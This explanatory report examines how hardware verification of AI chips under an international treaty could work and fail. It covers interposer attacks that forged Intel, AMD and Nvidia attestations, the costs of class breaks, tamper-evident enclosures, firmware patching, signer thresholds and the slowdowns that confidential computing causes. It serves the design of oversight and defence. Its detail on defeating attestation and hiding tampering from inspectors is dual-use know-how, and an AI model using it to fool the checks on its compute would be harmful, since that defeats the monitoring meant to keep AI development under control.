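A state that secretly breaks a treaty might put hundreds of specialists to work on its chips, and one that breaks it openly might use thousands, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical part of the flexHEG report. For comparison, the paper notes that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the company's cheating on emissions tests.

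A state that wants to steal a secret model may need to break into only one device, but a state that wants to escape limits on a whole fleet may have to alter thousands or millions. The Verifier therefore worries most about a class break, in which success on one chip leads to success on all of them.

A method that extracts one chip's secret key will usually work on other chips of the same design, even when every chip has its own key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports extracting the root secret from one generation of AMD server processors using software alone, which made it possible to forge attestations for any firmware version.

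Extracting a single key may be enough to defeat the hardware if the Verifier checks only that a key belongs to some genuine chip, because any number of machines can then use the same stolen key. A Verifier with a list of every chip's identity would notice one key being used to sign for the work of 10,000 chips, so the state would have to extract thousands of keys.

For a state that needs many chips, the cost of repeating an attack matters more than the cost of discovering it. Suppose the research costs $100 million and the state needs 10,000 chips. If each chip costs $1,000 to defeat, the total is $110 million. But if each attempt takes $50,000 of laboratory work and half of the attempts ruin a $30,000 chip, each success costs $130,000 on average (two attempts and one ruined chip), and the total rises to $1.4 billion.

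A state might accept even that. But it would need about 20,000 attempts. A laboratory that completed 50 a day would take more than a year, and many people would know about the work. A verification feature can therefore be useful even if a state can break it, as long as each break is slow.

### The attacks of 2025

The three attacks that attracted the most attention in 2025 were fast and cheap. All used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's main processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the data it stores in memory so that someone watching the connection should learn nothing useful.

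WireTap, published in September by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to prove it is running protected code. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could build the interposer for the attack from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain with protected hardware, reports that the attack took under 45 minutes. The researchers used a forged attestation to join another blockchain's test network, which then sent them its secret seed.

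Battering RAM, an attack announced the same day, cost even less. According to KU Leuven, its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham built a circuit board for under 50 euros that extracted sensitive data from protected Intel and AMD servers. Someone with brief access to a server, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with an older type of memory. A month later, the WireTap group and a colleague extended their attack to the current type in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues). Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they again spent less than $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had the highest trust rating, and signing keys from protected software on AMD's newest server processors. With an Intel key, they could make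 an unprotected machine appear genuine. The Ritual engineer notes that one forged report passed Intel's check at the highest level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

Nvidia's protection also relies on the server's Intel or AMD processor, so Chuang and colleagues did not need to extract a key from an Nvidia chip. They forged the processor's attestation, then presented a genuine attestation from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as if it were their own. They then ran AI workloads with no protection, while a remote user would have seen Nvidia's check succeed.

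This would be serious for a treaty that relied on confidential computing to run a Verifier's secret test on a Prover's secret model. The Prover could read the test and prepare a model to pass it, or invent the result. A location check is less vulnerable if the AI chip itself signs the timed reply.

The processor makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research does not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

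*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains the assumption behind this position. The same company usually owns the servers and runs the software that manages them. AMD's design guards against that software but assumes that the servers' owner won't attack the hardware. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat that protected hardware is supposed to withstand.

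The makers' assumption is reasonable for a large cloud company, which would lose customers if they caught it spying on them. It is much less reasonable for blockchain networks that let strangers join with machines they keep at home, and some of these networks had relied on the hardware so that they wouldn't have to trust those strangers. A treaty resembles the blockchain case because the chips would be held by a state that the other parties may not trust.

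### Why a treaty needs a different threat model

A threat model specifies which attackers and attacks a design is meant to withstand. The threat model in Nvidia's white paper on confidential computing includes "basic physical attacks" and excludes "sophisticated" ones. One goal is to stop interposers on a computer's internal connections, including those to main memory, from leaking data or code.

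That goal is broader than what Intel and AMD promise for the processors that Nvidia's system depends on. Gu and colleagues point out that any break of the protected area on the main processor also undermines the AI chip's protection. A Verifier would therefore have to read every supplier's threat model, and could count on protection only against attacks that all of them cover.

| | Renting protected chips | Verifying a treaty |
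|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | The cloud company's software or staff, or another customer | The state that controls the chips |
| Who runs the workload | A customer who wants the protection to work | The same state, or a company under its control |
| Physical attacks to withstand | Basic ones, according to Nvidia | Anything a national laboratory can do |
| Who must trust the manufacturer | The customer | Both states, one of which may control the manufacturer |
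| What silence from a chip means | A service failure, which Nvidia's model excludes | Possible cheating |

In a cloud, the customer works inside the protected area and the suspected attacker is outside it, but under a treaty the Prover may be in both places. Gu and colleagues say several known attacks on Nvidia chips typically require the attacker to share the victim's protected area. A cloud company would have to break in first, but a Prover running its own workload would already be inside, unless the Verifier controlled the software there.

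The treaty has one advantage, which is that an owner gains little by blocking the check. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, and say that nuclear non-proliferation already treats refusal as a sign of a violation.

### Six weaknesses of security in AI chips

In July 2025, two months before WireTap, Baker and colleagues published a list of six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips. Two concern the industry's record and habits, and the other four are inherent in the task.

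Security hardware has a mixed record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers and companies discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. One expert told Baker and colleagues that outside researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained. Apple has done better with the iPhone, where publicly known methods for bypassing secure boot now work only on phones whose software is years out of date. This is good evidence that a determined company can improve its security, although a state may know methods that the public does not.

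The experts Baker and colleagues interviewed often recommended keeping secrets in a part of the chip that does nothing else. Nvidia's AI chips instead use a processor that also performs other functions. At the time, Nvidia also had no programme for paying outsiders who report flaws. Companies with such programmes rarely offer more than $100,000, and a state that wanted to evade a treaty could easily outbid them.

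The first inherent obstacle is the trade-off between speed and security. An earlier Intel design for personal computers used stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a weaker method, which the TEE.fail attack exploited.

Another obstacle is that the Verifier does not control the buildings where the chips operate. This matters because each of the 2025 attacks began with access to the server. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras as a partial remedy.

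The attacks also showed how hard it is to adapt hardware after manufacture, since Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. The researchers used ordinary servers, so the attacks did not involve the remaining obstacle, an untrusted supply chain.

### Guards and endorsements

Until processors have better memory encryption, the simplest defence is to keep attackers away from the hardware. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An outsider would struggle to get an interposer into such a building, and a dishonest employee would have to involve or evade colleagues.

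An ordinary attestation does not show where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation running a guarded building sign a certificate for each processor's unique identity number. The Verifier checks the usual attestation and then confirms the number matches the certificate. Someone who attacked a processor at home could still forge its reports, but could not pass it off as one of the organisation's machines. In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

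Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot reach the guarded machines, and excludes mismanagement and tampering in the supply chain. This makes sense for a company that trusts its cloud provider. Under a treaty, the Prover employs the guards, so the certificate would only confirm that the suspected party held the machine.

The idea becomes more useful if someone else signs the certificates. Inspectors from both sides could list each processor's number when they first examined it, and the Verifier would accept reports only from listed processors. A key stolen from an unlisted machine would be useless, and the state could not use one listed machine's key to vouch for many others. But the certificate would not show whether anyone had opened the machine since the inspection.

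### Enclosures that react to tampering

A sealed enclosure could protect a machine between inspections. Makers of cryptographic devices have used such enclosures for decades, and Petrie and Aarne describe how engineers might adapt them to AI chips. A fine conductive mesh surrounds the protected parts, and sensors monitor its electrical properties. If someone cuts or drills through the mesh, the device erases its keys or permanently disables the chip. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off.

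In a design without a battery, the device derives its secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those irregularities, so the device can no longer produce the key or sign attestations. Petrie and Aarne warn that this design might react too slowly to some attacks unless engineers add active sensors.

An enclosure around a whole server would address the 2025 attacks, because an attacker would have to get through it before fitting an interposer. An enclosure around the AI chip alone would leave the main processor's memory exposed. Larger enclosures are also easier to fit to existing equipment, but they give an attacker more surface to probe, and one successful break-in exposes every chip inside.

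Heat and repairs make AI chips harder to protect than a small cryptographic device. Some AI chips give off as much as 1,200 watts, so the protective boundary has to let air or liquid through or conduct heat very well. The chips also fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. If technicians had to open an enclosure after each fault, the seal would offer little protection. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, so that the enclosure can stay closed after a few have failed.

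There is little evidence on how well enclosures would hold up against a state. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest US certification for resisting physical attack, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how the protections work, so the lack of public breaks may partly reflect a lack of public study. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate the cost per device, which would largely determine whether a state could afford to defeat thousands of them.

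### Why tamper evidence asks less of the hardware

A Verifier that relies on tamper resistance alone needs hardware that stops the attacker, but if inspectors visit, the hardware only needs to make tampering detectable at least some of the time.

Tamper resistance alone lets a state hide its failed break-ins, but inspections can expose them. Suppose an enclosure stops nine break-in attempts out of ten, and a state needs 5,000 altered chips. Without inspections, the state can make 50,000 attempts, keep the 5,000 that succeed and throw the rest away. If inspectors count every device, the state also has to explain 45,000 ruined ones.

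The traces do not have to be reliable either. The formula for random checks of network records, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, also applies to inspections, with *p* now the share of altered devices multiplied by the chance that an inspector notices the alteration. If 5% of devices are altered, 200 are inspected and the seals reveal half of all interference, the chance of finding at least one altered device is 99%. If the seals reveal only a tenth, the chance is 63%, rising to 98% after four such inspections.

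This is why Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures sufficient for verification. They would probably not need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism, so they might also be quicker to develop. Baker and colleagues likewise require only that secure boot be tamper-evident, but add that this works only with random inspections.

The calculation assumes that each altered device has its own chance of exposing the state. If the state finds a way to defeat the seal without leaving a trace, known as a class break, that chance falls to zero for every device and more inspections will not help. Battering RAM shows that ordinary servers already have this problem, since an attacker can insert the circuit board and remove it again. A server would need a seal before inspections could reveal such an attack. Experience with older seals suggests that some seals will prove weak. Using several unrelated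 seals would help, because the state would then need a traceless method for each.

Inspectors also have to choose for themselves which devices to inspect, and account for those they cannot see. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a cheater might physically tamper with only a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. AI chips fail often, which would make such excuses more believable, so the Verifier should insist on receiving the remains of failed devices.

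Tamper evidence does not restrain a state that no longer cares about discovery. If the state expelled the inspectors and opened the enclosures, the Verifier would learn nothing new from the broken seals. To stop the state from using the chips after that, each enclosure would have to disable its chips before anyone could bypass it. Because the state could work openly on the whole fleet once the inspectors were gone, a treaty that relies on chips to enforce its rules needs much stronger hardware than one that uses them only to detect violations.

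### Chips built for the purpose, and who builds them

The 2025 attacks succeeded against processors whose makers had not tried to protect them from interposers, so they are weak evidence about chips designed to resist tampering by their owners. The memory encryption was flawed because the makers chose to protect more memory at a tolerable speed. Intel's older design shows that stronger protection was possible for a smaller amount of memory.

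Nvidia's AI chips keep their fast memory inside the same sealed package as the processor, so an attacker cannot put a cheap circuit board between the two. Gu and colleagues describe opening the package to probe the connections as technically difficult, with a high risk of destroying the chip. But a state with thousands of chips could accept losing many of them, and nobody has published a figure for how often its laboratories would succeed.

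The attacks show that a valid attestation does not prove that nobody has interfered with the machine. They also give designers of treaty hardware reason to doubt published estimates of an attacker's costs, since one was about 170 times too high.

No enclosure can protect against a flaw that someone built into the chip before sealing it. Petrie and Aarne expect that states subject to a treaty may help design and make the hardware, which would let them add subtle weaknesses. For example, a state could make an enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser. A state that supplied the hardware could also hide a way to sabotage its rival's computations, perhaps by causing errors that look like ordinary faults.

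Control of the supply chain therefore matters to both sides. If China used American chips under a treaty, the United States might trust the chips' reports, but China would have reason to fear sabotage. The United States would have little reason to trust reports from chips that China designed itself. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows the attestation key or the secret behind it. The Ritual engineer suggests that a government could force a manufacturer to hand over such secrets, but calls this speculative.

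Baker and colleagues propose that manufacturers disclose their designs and that the other side check finished chips against them. Taking random samples apart could reveal a change that affects a whole production run, if the change is visible. A copied key leaves no mark on the chip, so sampling would not find it. If each device generated its own keys, as O'Gara and colleagues propose, both sides would still have to check that the circuit generates them at random.

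## Whether flaws can be repaired after the chips are sold

Determined attackers will probably find flaws in any verification feature, so it matters a great deal whether engineers can fix them in chips already in data centres. Engineers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but others last as long as the chip. Even a successful fix is of little use to the Verifier until the Verifier can confirm that the Prover has installed it.

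### What different flaws need

The table sorts flaws by what it takes to repair them. The examples come from AMD and Intel server processors, which Nvidia's confidential computing also depends on.

| What the repair needs | Example | Possible on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware | BadRAM, a 2024 attack that reached protected memory | Yes |
| New keys | Intel attestation keys that researchers extracted in 2025 | Yes, unless the chip's root secret has leaked |
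| A new algorithm | AMD's check on microcode updates, which used an unsuitable function | Only if updatable code can take over the job |
| New silicon | Memory encryption that always turns the same data into the same ciphertext | No |

A repairable flaw and an unrepairable one can look very similar. The same team published BadRAM and, a year later, Battering RAM. Both attacks redirect the processor's memory accesses to the wrong place. BadRAM did this by making a memory module report twice its real capacity, which KU Leuven says Intel and AMD have since fixed in software. Battering RAM starts redirecting only after the machine has started, so it gets past a check at start-up, and the researchers say the remaining weakness is in the hardware.

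When a key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke it, which tells Verifiers to stop accepting it. Intel did this after the TEE.fail researchers built a program that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel warned that the checking tool supplied with the program contained an old copy of the revocation list and would still accept the fakes. The machine can get a new key, and Sakurai notes that attestation keys change with every security update. But an attacker who extracted the old key through a flaw in the silicon can extract the new one the same way.

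The memory encryption exploited in the 2025 attacks is deterministic. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory can tell when a value repeats. A circuit in the processor does the encrypting, and no update can change that circuit. Intel's older design for personal computers avoided the repeated ciphertext by varying the encryption at each write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it affected performance. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

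AMD's microcode flaw, CVE-2024-56161, could easily have been just as permanent, because the code that checks AMD's signature on each microcode update is in read-only memory. Microcode is the lowest layer of instructions in a processor. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the explanation from the Google researchers who found the flaw. The check used a function called CMAC instead of a proper hash. CMAC is safe for this purpose only while its key stays secret, but every affected processor had to contain the same key, so anyone who read it from one chip could attack all the others. AMD had used an example key from a US government publication. With it, the researchers could make AMD's processors accept microcode that AMD had never signed.

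AMD could repair this flaw because its processors contain a separate security processor whose firmware it can update. The update replaces the faulty checking routine with one that uses a secure hash function, before the main processor can load any tampered microcode. If the same mistake had been in the first code that the security processor runs, nothing earlier in the sequence could have corrected it.

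The repair took months to reach everyone. Google reported the flaw in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix in December. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating-system update cannot complete the repair, so equipment makers then had to build the fix into their machines' start-up software. One maker appears to have released the patch in January 2025, before AMD had announced the flaw. AMD added its newest generation of processors to the affected list only in April, and aimed to deliver one of the last fixes, for an embedded processor, in May.

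The manufacturer also has to be willing to fix the flaw. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes two leaks between customers who use separate partitions of the same Nvidia GH200 chip. One comes from hardware counters that the partitions share, and the other from the driver, which is ordinary software. A spying program could estimate the length of the text another customer's language model was processing, with an average error of about five tokens (word fragments). Nvidia replied that it did not consider this a security issue, partly because the leaked information is coarse. That may satisfy most cloud customers, but a Verifier running a secret test beside a Prover's workload might be less comfortable, and it could not write the fix itself.

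### How a Verifier learns that a patch is in place

An attestation can include the firmware's version number, but a broken older version could report a newer number. AMD prevents this by giving each version a different signing key. Shen and Qin describe the method, which starts from a root secret in the chip. In simplified form, the root secret belongs to version 255. Hashing it once gives the secret for version 254, hashing that gives the secret for version 253, and so on down to 0.

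Firmware version 10 therefore receives a secret that the chip has hashed 245 times. Someone who breaks that version can keep hashing to get the secrets for versions 9 and below, but can't get the secret for version 11, because that would require reversing a hash. If version 11 contains the patch, the Verifier requires a report signed with version 11's key and rejects anything older. AMD's earlier processors used one key for every version, so an owner could reinstall old firmware, extract the key and claim to be running any version.

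The newer method fails if the root secret leaks. This happened with Milan, the first processor generation to use the method and the one Shen and Qin attacked. An unpatched Milan processor can now pass as a patched one. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on an older flaw. According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, firmware has blocked the attack's first step, exploiting that flaw, since 2021.

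This is a reasonable answer for customers whose cloud company keeps its firmware up to date. But the permanent start-up code in these processors lets an owner reinstall firmware older than the 2021 fix. A Prover could do that deliberately, extract the secret and then claim to be fully patched. A Verifier that knew about the attack would have to stop relying on reports from that whole generation of processors, whatever firmware version they listed.

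The Verifier also needs a current list of which versions are safe. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* shows five rounds of updates to this list between February 2024 and February 2026. Intel makes each update available on the day it discloses the flaws, but a Verifier using the default settings gets it 12 months later. A machine without the fixes that Intel disclosed on 10 February 2026 can therefore still pass the default check until 10 February 2027.

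The delay gives companies time to update their machines before attestation starts to fail. Intel describes how an operator can save the old list the day before a new one appears and keep using it for a while. Under a treaty, the Verifier, not the Prover, should decide which list to use. It would have to fetch each list itself and set a deadline, perhaps of a few weeks, after which it would stop accepting reports from unpatched chips.

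Once support for a processor ends, Intel stops assessing it for new flaws, and from the next round of updates the processor cannot get a positive attestation result. This avoids vouching for a processor that Intel no longer checks, but it is awkward for a treaty because the machine can keep computing for years. The parties would have to retire such machines, pay the manufacturer to keep supporting them, or check them by other means.

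A patch does not make the reports that chips signed before it trustworthy. Suppose a chip goes on sale in 2028 and engineers fix a serious flaw in 2030. The signatures from those two years are still valid, but some of the reports may come from firmware that the Prover had altered. If the Verifier stored each report when it arrived, it can rule out forgeries by people who learned of the flaw from the public announcement, but not by a state that found the flaw first. To establish what happened in those two years, the Verifier would need evidence that did not come from the chip, such as network tap records or inspection results.

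### Replacing a broken algorithm

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace a device's algorithms and keys without replacing the device. Designers have usually wanted it because they expect quantum computers to break the digital signatures in common use. The recent history of the HAWK signature scheme gives them another reason.

HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not break. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic announced, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), that its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Strength is usually counted in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, which is within reach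 of a wealthy attacker. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find the attack. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the damage was small. If a chip maker had relied on HAWK alone to check firmware and put that check in read-only memory, every chip of that design would have had a weakened check that nobody could change. A cautious maker would have chosen an older scheme. Still, experts studied HAWK for two years without finding the attack, so more study before a mandate could also miss flaws.

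Where a chip's cryptography is stored determines how much of it engineers can replace after sale. They can usually change the algorithm that signs attestations if it runs in firmware, along with the certificates and the rules for accepting them. They cannot change the root secret in the fuses or the permanent start-up code, which checks the signature on the next piece of firmware. If an attacker can break the algorithm used for that check, they can load forged firmware at start-up, and better algorithms in later firmware will not help.

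As a precaution, the permanent code can require two signatures that use unrelated algorithms. If each algorithm had a 5% chance of failing during the chip's life, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The true figure would probably be higher, since an AI model good enough to break one might also break the other.

Designers also have to leave room for algorithms they have not chosen yet. A signature in ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant scheme that the US government standardised in 2024, takes up about 3,300 bytes at its middle security level, compared with 96 bytes in one widely used older scheme. A chip without spare memory for longer keys and signatures could not switch to such a scheme, even if its firmware were easy to update.

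A chip that signs one report a day can run a new algorithm slowly in software, but a security processor that has to keep up with a cluster's traffic may need dedicated circuits. In his talk *flexHEG*, David "davidad" Dalrymple, who helped write the flexHEG report, recommends including the best available circuits for quantum-resistant cryptography from the start, because the chip may need them before it wears out.

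Version counters can run out. Each layer of AMD's firmware has a version number with only 256 possible values, which is plenty for a few security updates a year. But Davidad wants flexHEG devices to receive new rules as often as every ten minutes, which would use up a counter of this size in less than two days. The rules would need a separate, much larger counter.

Leaving room on a chip for future keys can itself create a weakness, and it is useful only if the chip can reliably verify who is authorized to add them. AMD's Milan processors let someone add a signing key after manufacture, and Shen and Qin used this feature in one of their two routes to the root secret. They recommend leaving the feature out of processors of this kind.

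### Who may sign an update

Anyone who can sign a chip's firmware can repair a verification feature, but can also remove it, make it send false reports or add a command that shuts the chip down. The manufacturer normally controls signing on commercial chips. A treaty between the United States and China that relied on firmware signed by Nvidia would leave China dependent on a company subject to American law.

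For the flexHEG design, Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept a firmware update only if *k* out of *n* named parties have signed it, so a thief would have to steal *k* keys to install a false update. The device hashes the new firmware, checks each signature against its list of authorised parties, ignores duplicates and installs the firmware once it has counted *k* valid signatures.

Choosing *k*, the number of signatures an update requires, is a political problem. Suppose the United States and China each appoint two signers and a neutral country appoints a fifth. If three signatures are enough, either rival could impose an update with the neutral country's help. If four are required, neither can impose an update without at least one signature from the other side, but each can block every update by withholding its two signatures. Any single threshold that lets a state block updates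 it fears also lets it block repairs its rival needs, including the repair of a flaw it is secretly exploiting.

A treaty could reduce the damage from delays in approving repairs by specifying what happens if the signers miss a deadline. For example, if they had not approved a repair within 30 days, reports from the affected chips might stop counting as evidence of compliance, and inspections would have to replace them. A state could still block the repair, but it would gain less by doing so.

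Petrie and Aarne also suggest different approval thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority of signers, while changing a setting within an agreed range might need a smaller one. This would help with Davidad's ten-minute updates, which he wants partly so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. Nobody could review new code in ten minutes, but the signers could examine a range of settings in advance and then switch between them quickly.

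Petrie and Aarne point out that updates can be voluntary for the Prover if the device only reports, because each report shows which version produced it and the Verifier can refuse reports from old versions. If the device enforces rules, however, the owner could escape a new rule by never installing the update. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest expiring licences that specify the oldest version the device may run. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but make more work for honest operators.

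A secure data centre could receive these updates without connecting to the internet. Licences and new firmware could arrive through a data diode, a link that physically lets data in but not out. But attestations could not leave through that link, so the Verifier would have to visit to confirm that the update was installed, or trust the chip to enforce the deadline by itself.

Davidad also wants a quorum of signers to be able to change who the signers are, so that one country or a small group could start the scheme and others could join later without new chips. This would make an early start less binding, but it would also let a large enough majority remove a member that had accepted the hardware on the understanding that it would have a say.

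Owners might therefore want promises that no later update could break. Petrie and Aarne describe a fallback version of the rules that would let the chip run at reduced performance and that nobody could revoke. Davidad wants owners to be able to trust that a flexHEG device will never covertly spy on them, whatever firmware it later receives. To keep such promises, designers have to prevent updates from changing them, so any mistakes in them can't be fixed either. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that if the fallback version had a security flaw, nobody could patch it without the users' cooperation, and a user who benefited from the flaw would have no reason to cooperate.

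Secret updates are another worry. A signature proves that the signers approved an update, but Petrie and Aarne note that proving a party has *not* signed something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key. Enough signers acting together could therefore secretly prepare a special version for one data centre. Devices could help prevent this by accepting only updates that had already appeared in a public log, but publishing an update before it was installed would alert attackers to the flaw it fixed. AMD's customers faced this risk when their patch came out early.

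### What AI changes

AI is likely to help people find more flaws and prevent more of them. A government can easily afford a $100,000 attack on a signature scheme, but so can a company designing a chip worth billions. The company can run the same AI models against its own design before manufacturing it.

Before production, designers can test permanent circuits only with the AI models available at the time, but attackers can keep looking for flaws for as long as the chip is in use, with better models each year. If a function is in firmware, designers can also use the newer models to find flaws, then send out repairs. Progress in AI is therefore a reason to put as little as possible in permanent circuits.

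Proving in advance that the code is correct would help with what remains. Formal verification produces a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, and a small, well-tested program checks the proof. Davidad cites HACMS, a US defence research project of the 2010s that he says demonstrated software with no exploitable bugs. He considers such verification generally possible but laborious, for example if Nvidia's drivers were added to seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel, and then verified. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years.

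AI has since made this kind of work much cheaper. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that, in a project with a company called Theorem, Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it found.

Each proof covers only the property it states. One proof, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows only that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error when the input is below a set size. A program with no memory errors can still leak a key or approve the wrong firmware.

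Proofs that a chip correctly implements its design would not have prevented some of the worst flaws described here. AMD's code could have computed CMAC perfectly and still been insecure, because CMAC was the wrong function to use. The memory encryption in the 2025 attacks worked as its designers intended. A proof that a chip implemented HAWK correctly would not have revealed the weakness in HAWK's mathematics. To catch such mistakes, someone has to state and prove the security property that matters, which is often the hardest part. Davidad himself thinks it is less clear that anyone can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks.

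Mathematical proofs could ease the dispute over who signs updates. A rival can run the proof-checking program on its own computers, so it does not have to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof. If every update came with a proof that it left the agreed reporting functions intact and added no way to shut the chip down, the signers could approve repairs faster. They would still have to agree on how to express those properties mathematically and trust that the chip ran the code as described.

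The start-up code in read-only memory is probably the best place to begin, since it is short and has to be right before the chip leaves the factory. Shen and Qin call for rigorous auditing of this code in AMD's processors. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop open, highly vetted designs for secure boot, which chip makers would then have to adopt. Chips sold before chip makers adopt these designs will keep their original start-up code.

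## What verification features cost in speed and money

A verification feature can slow the chip's computations, use up area and power on the chip, delay the product while engineers work on the feature, and force owners to replace their chips if the feature fails. Researchers have measured only the slowdown in any detail, and mostly for confidential computing, which does much more than a location check requires.

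### Measured slowdowns

In the summer of 2026, two researchers at the company Confidential.ai published *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran each workload with the protection on and off, keeping the disks and chips the same, on a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips. The table shows how much the protection reduced throughput (work completed per second).

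| Workload | Chips | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Running an 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Running a 72-billion-parameter model, improved software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model, improved software | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same model | 8 | About 3% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 8 | 12% |
| The same training with less precise numbers | 8 | 19% |

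Nvidia's own test results are slightly worse than its advertising. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, it promises 98% of normal performance. In its tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on the newer B300, the loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% and was 2% or less in only two of the 14 tests.

In an earlier study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (September 2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on one rented H100 and lost 4.4% to 7.5% of its speed. The loss was smaller when the chip handled more requests at once or longer inputs. The researchers expected a noticeably larger slowdown on Blackwell, because the H100 did not encrypt its own memory or its links to other chips. With well-tuned software, the slowdown when running models on Blackwell has turned out to be smaller.

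The two studies used different models, software and server processors, so they do not show that the newer chip is better. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested the H100 again ten months later and found much larger speed losses: 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Their paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed. Software and workload seem to matter at least as much as chip generation.

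### Where the time goes

The protection hardly slows the chip's arithmetic. Most of the delay comes from sending instructions and data to and from the chip.

Whenever the server's main processor tells a B200 to start a piece of work, encrypting the instruction adds about 12 microseconds. In one of the Confidential.ai tests, a small model needed about 185 such instructions for each step in generating text. Encrypting them added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, making it 50% longer. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of instructions and sending it as one. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

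Copying data causes another delay. Normally, the chip returns the text it has just generated while it works on the next step. With the protection on, standard software makes the chip wait for each copy to finish. Moving the copying to a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) removes most of the wait, but the most widely used programs for running models did not yet do this by default.

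These delays matter less for large workloads because they are roughly fixed for each step. A delay of 11 microseconds is 0.05% of a step that takes 22 milliseconds. When several chips share a model, longer answers also reduce the performance loss, because the chips exchange the most data while reading the question, which they do only once. Lengthening the answers from 256 to 2,048 tokens cut the loss from 14% to about 1%.

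The slowdown from encrypting the links between chips grows with the traffic. On eight B200s, encryption caused no measurable slowdown with eight simultaneous requests and a slowdown of about 5% with 64. In training, where chips exchange data constantly, it accounted for the entire slowdown.

Faster chips could suffer a larger slowdown. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that the same software lost about 10% of its speed on a slower Blackwell chip and 26% on a B300. The B300 finished its calculations sooner but still had to wait for the encrypted connection. Changing one setting reduced the loss for one model from 21% to 9%. Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential cloud company Phala, attribute only about one percentage point of that 9% to the protection and the rest to the new setting, which also slows an unprotected chip. An owner would still lose the full 9% compared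 with the best unprotected setup.

Start-up is slower too. A 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load onto a protected B300 with the default software. Yin and Wang reduced this to about eight seconds by sending the data through several encrypted channels in parallel and opening them in advance. Loading time matters to cloud companies that often restart servers or switch models.

### What the benchmarks leave out

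None of these tests covered a training run spread across many servers. With the protection on, chips in different servers cannot exchange data directly, so the data must go through the main processors. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for H100s connected this way, compared with 40 without the protection. The largest training runs use thousands of chips, so they could lose far more than the 12% lost on eight chips.

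The benchmarks also measure the price of protection that researchers broke in 2025. Stronger memory encryption on the main processor might slow it further.

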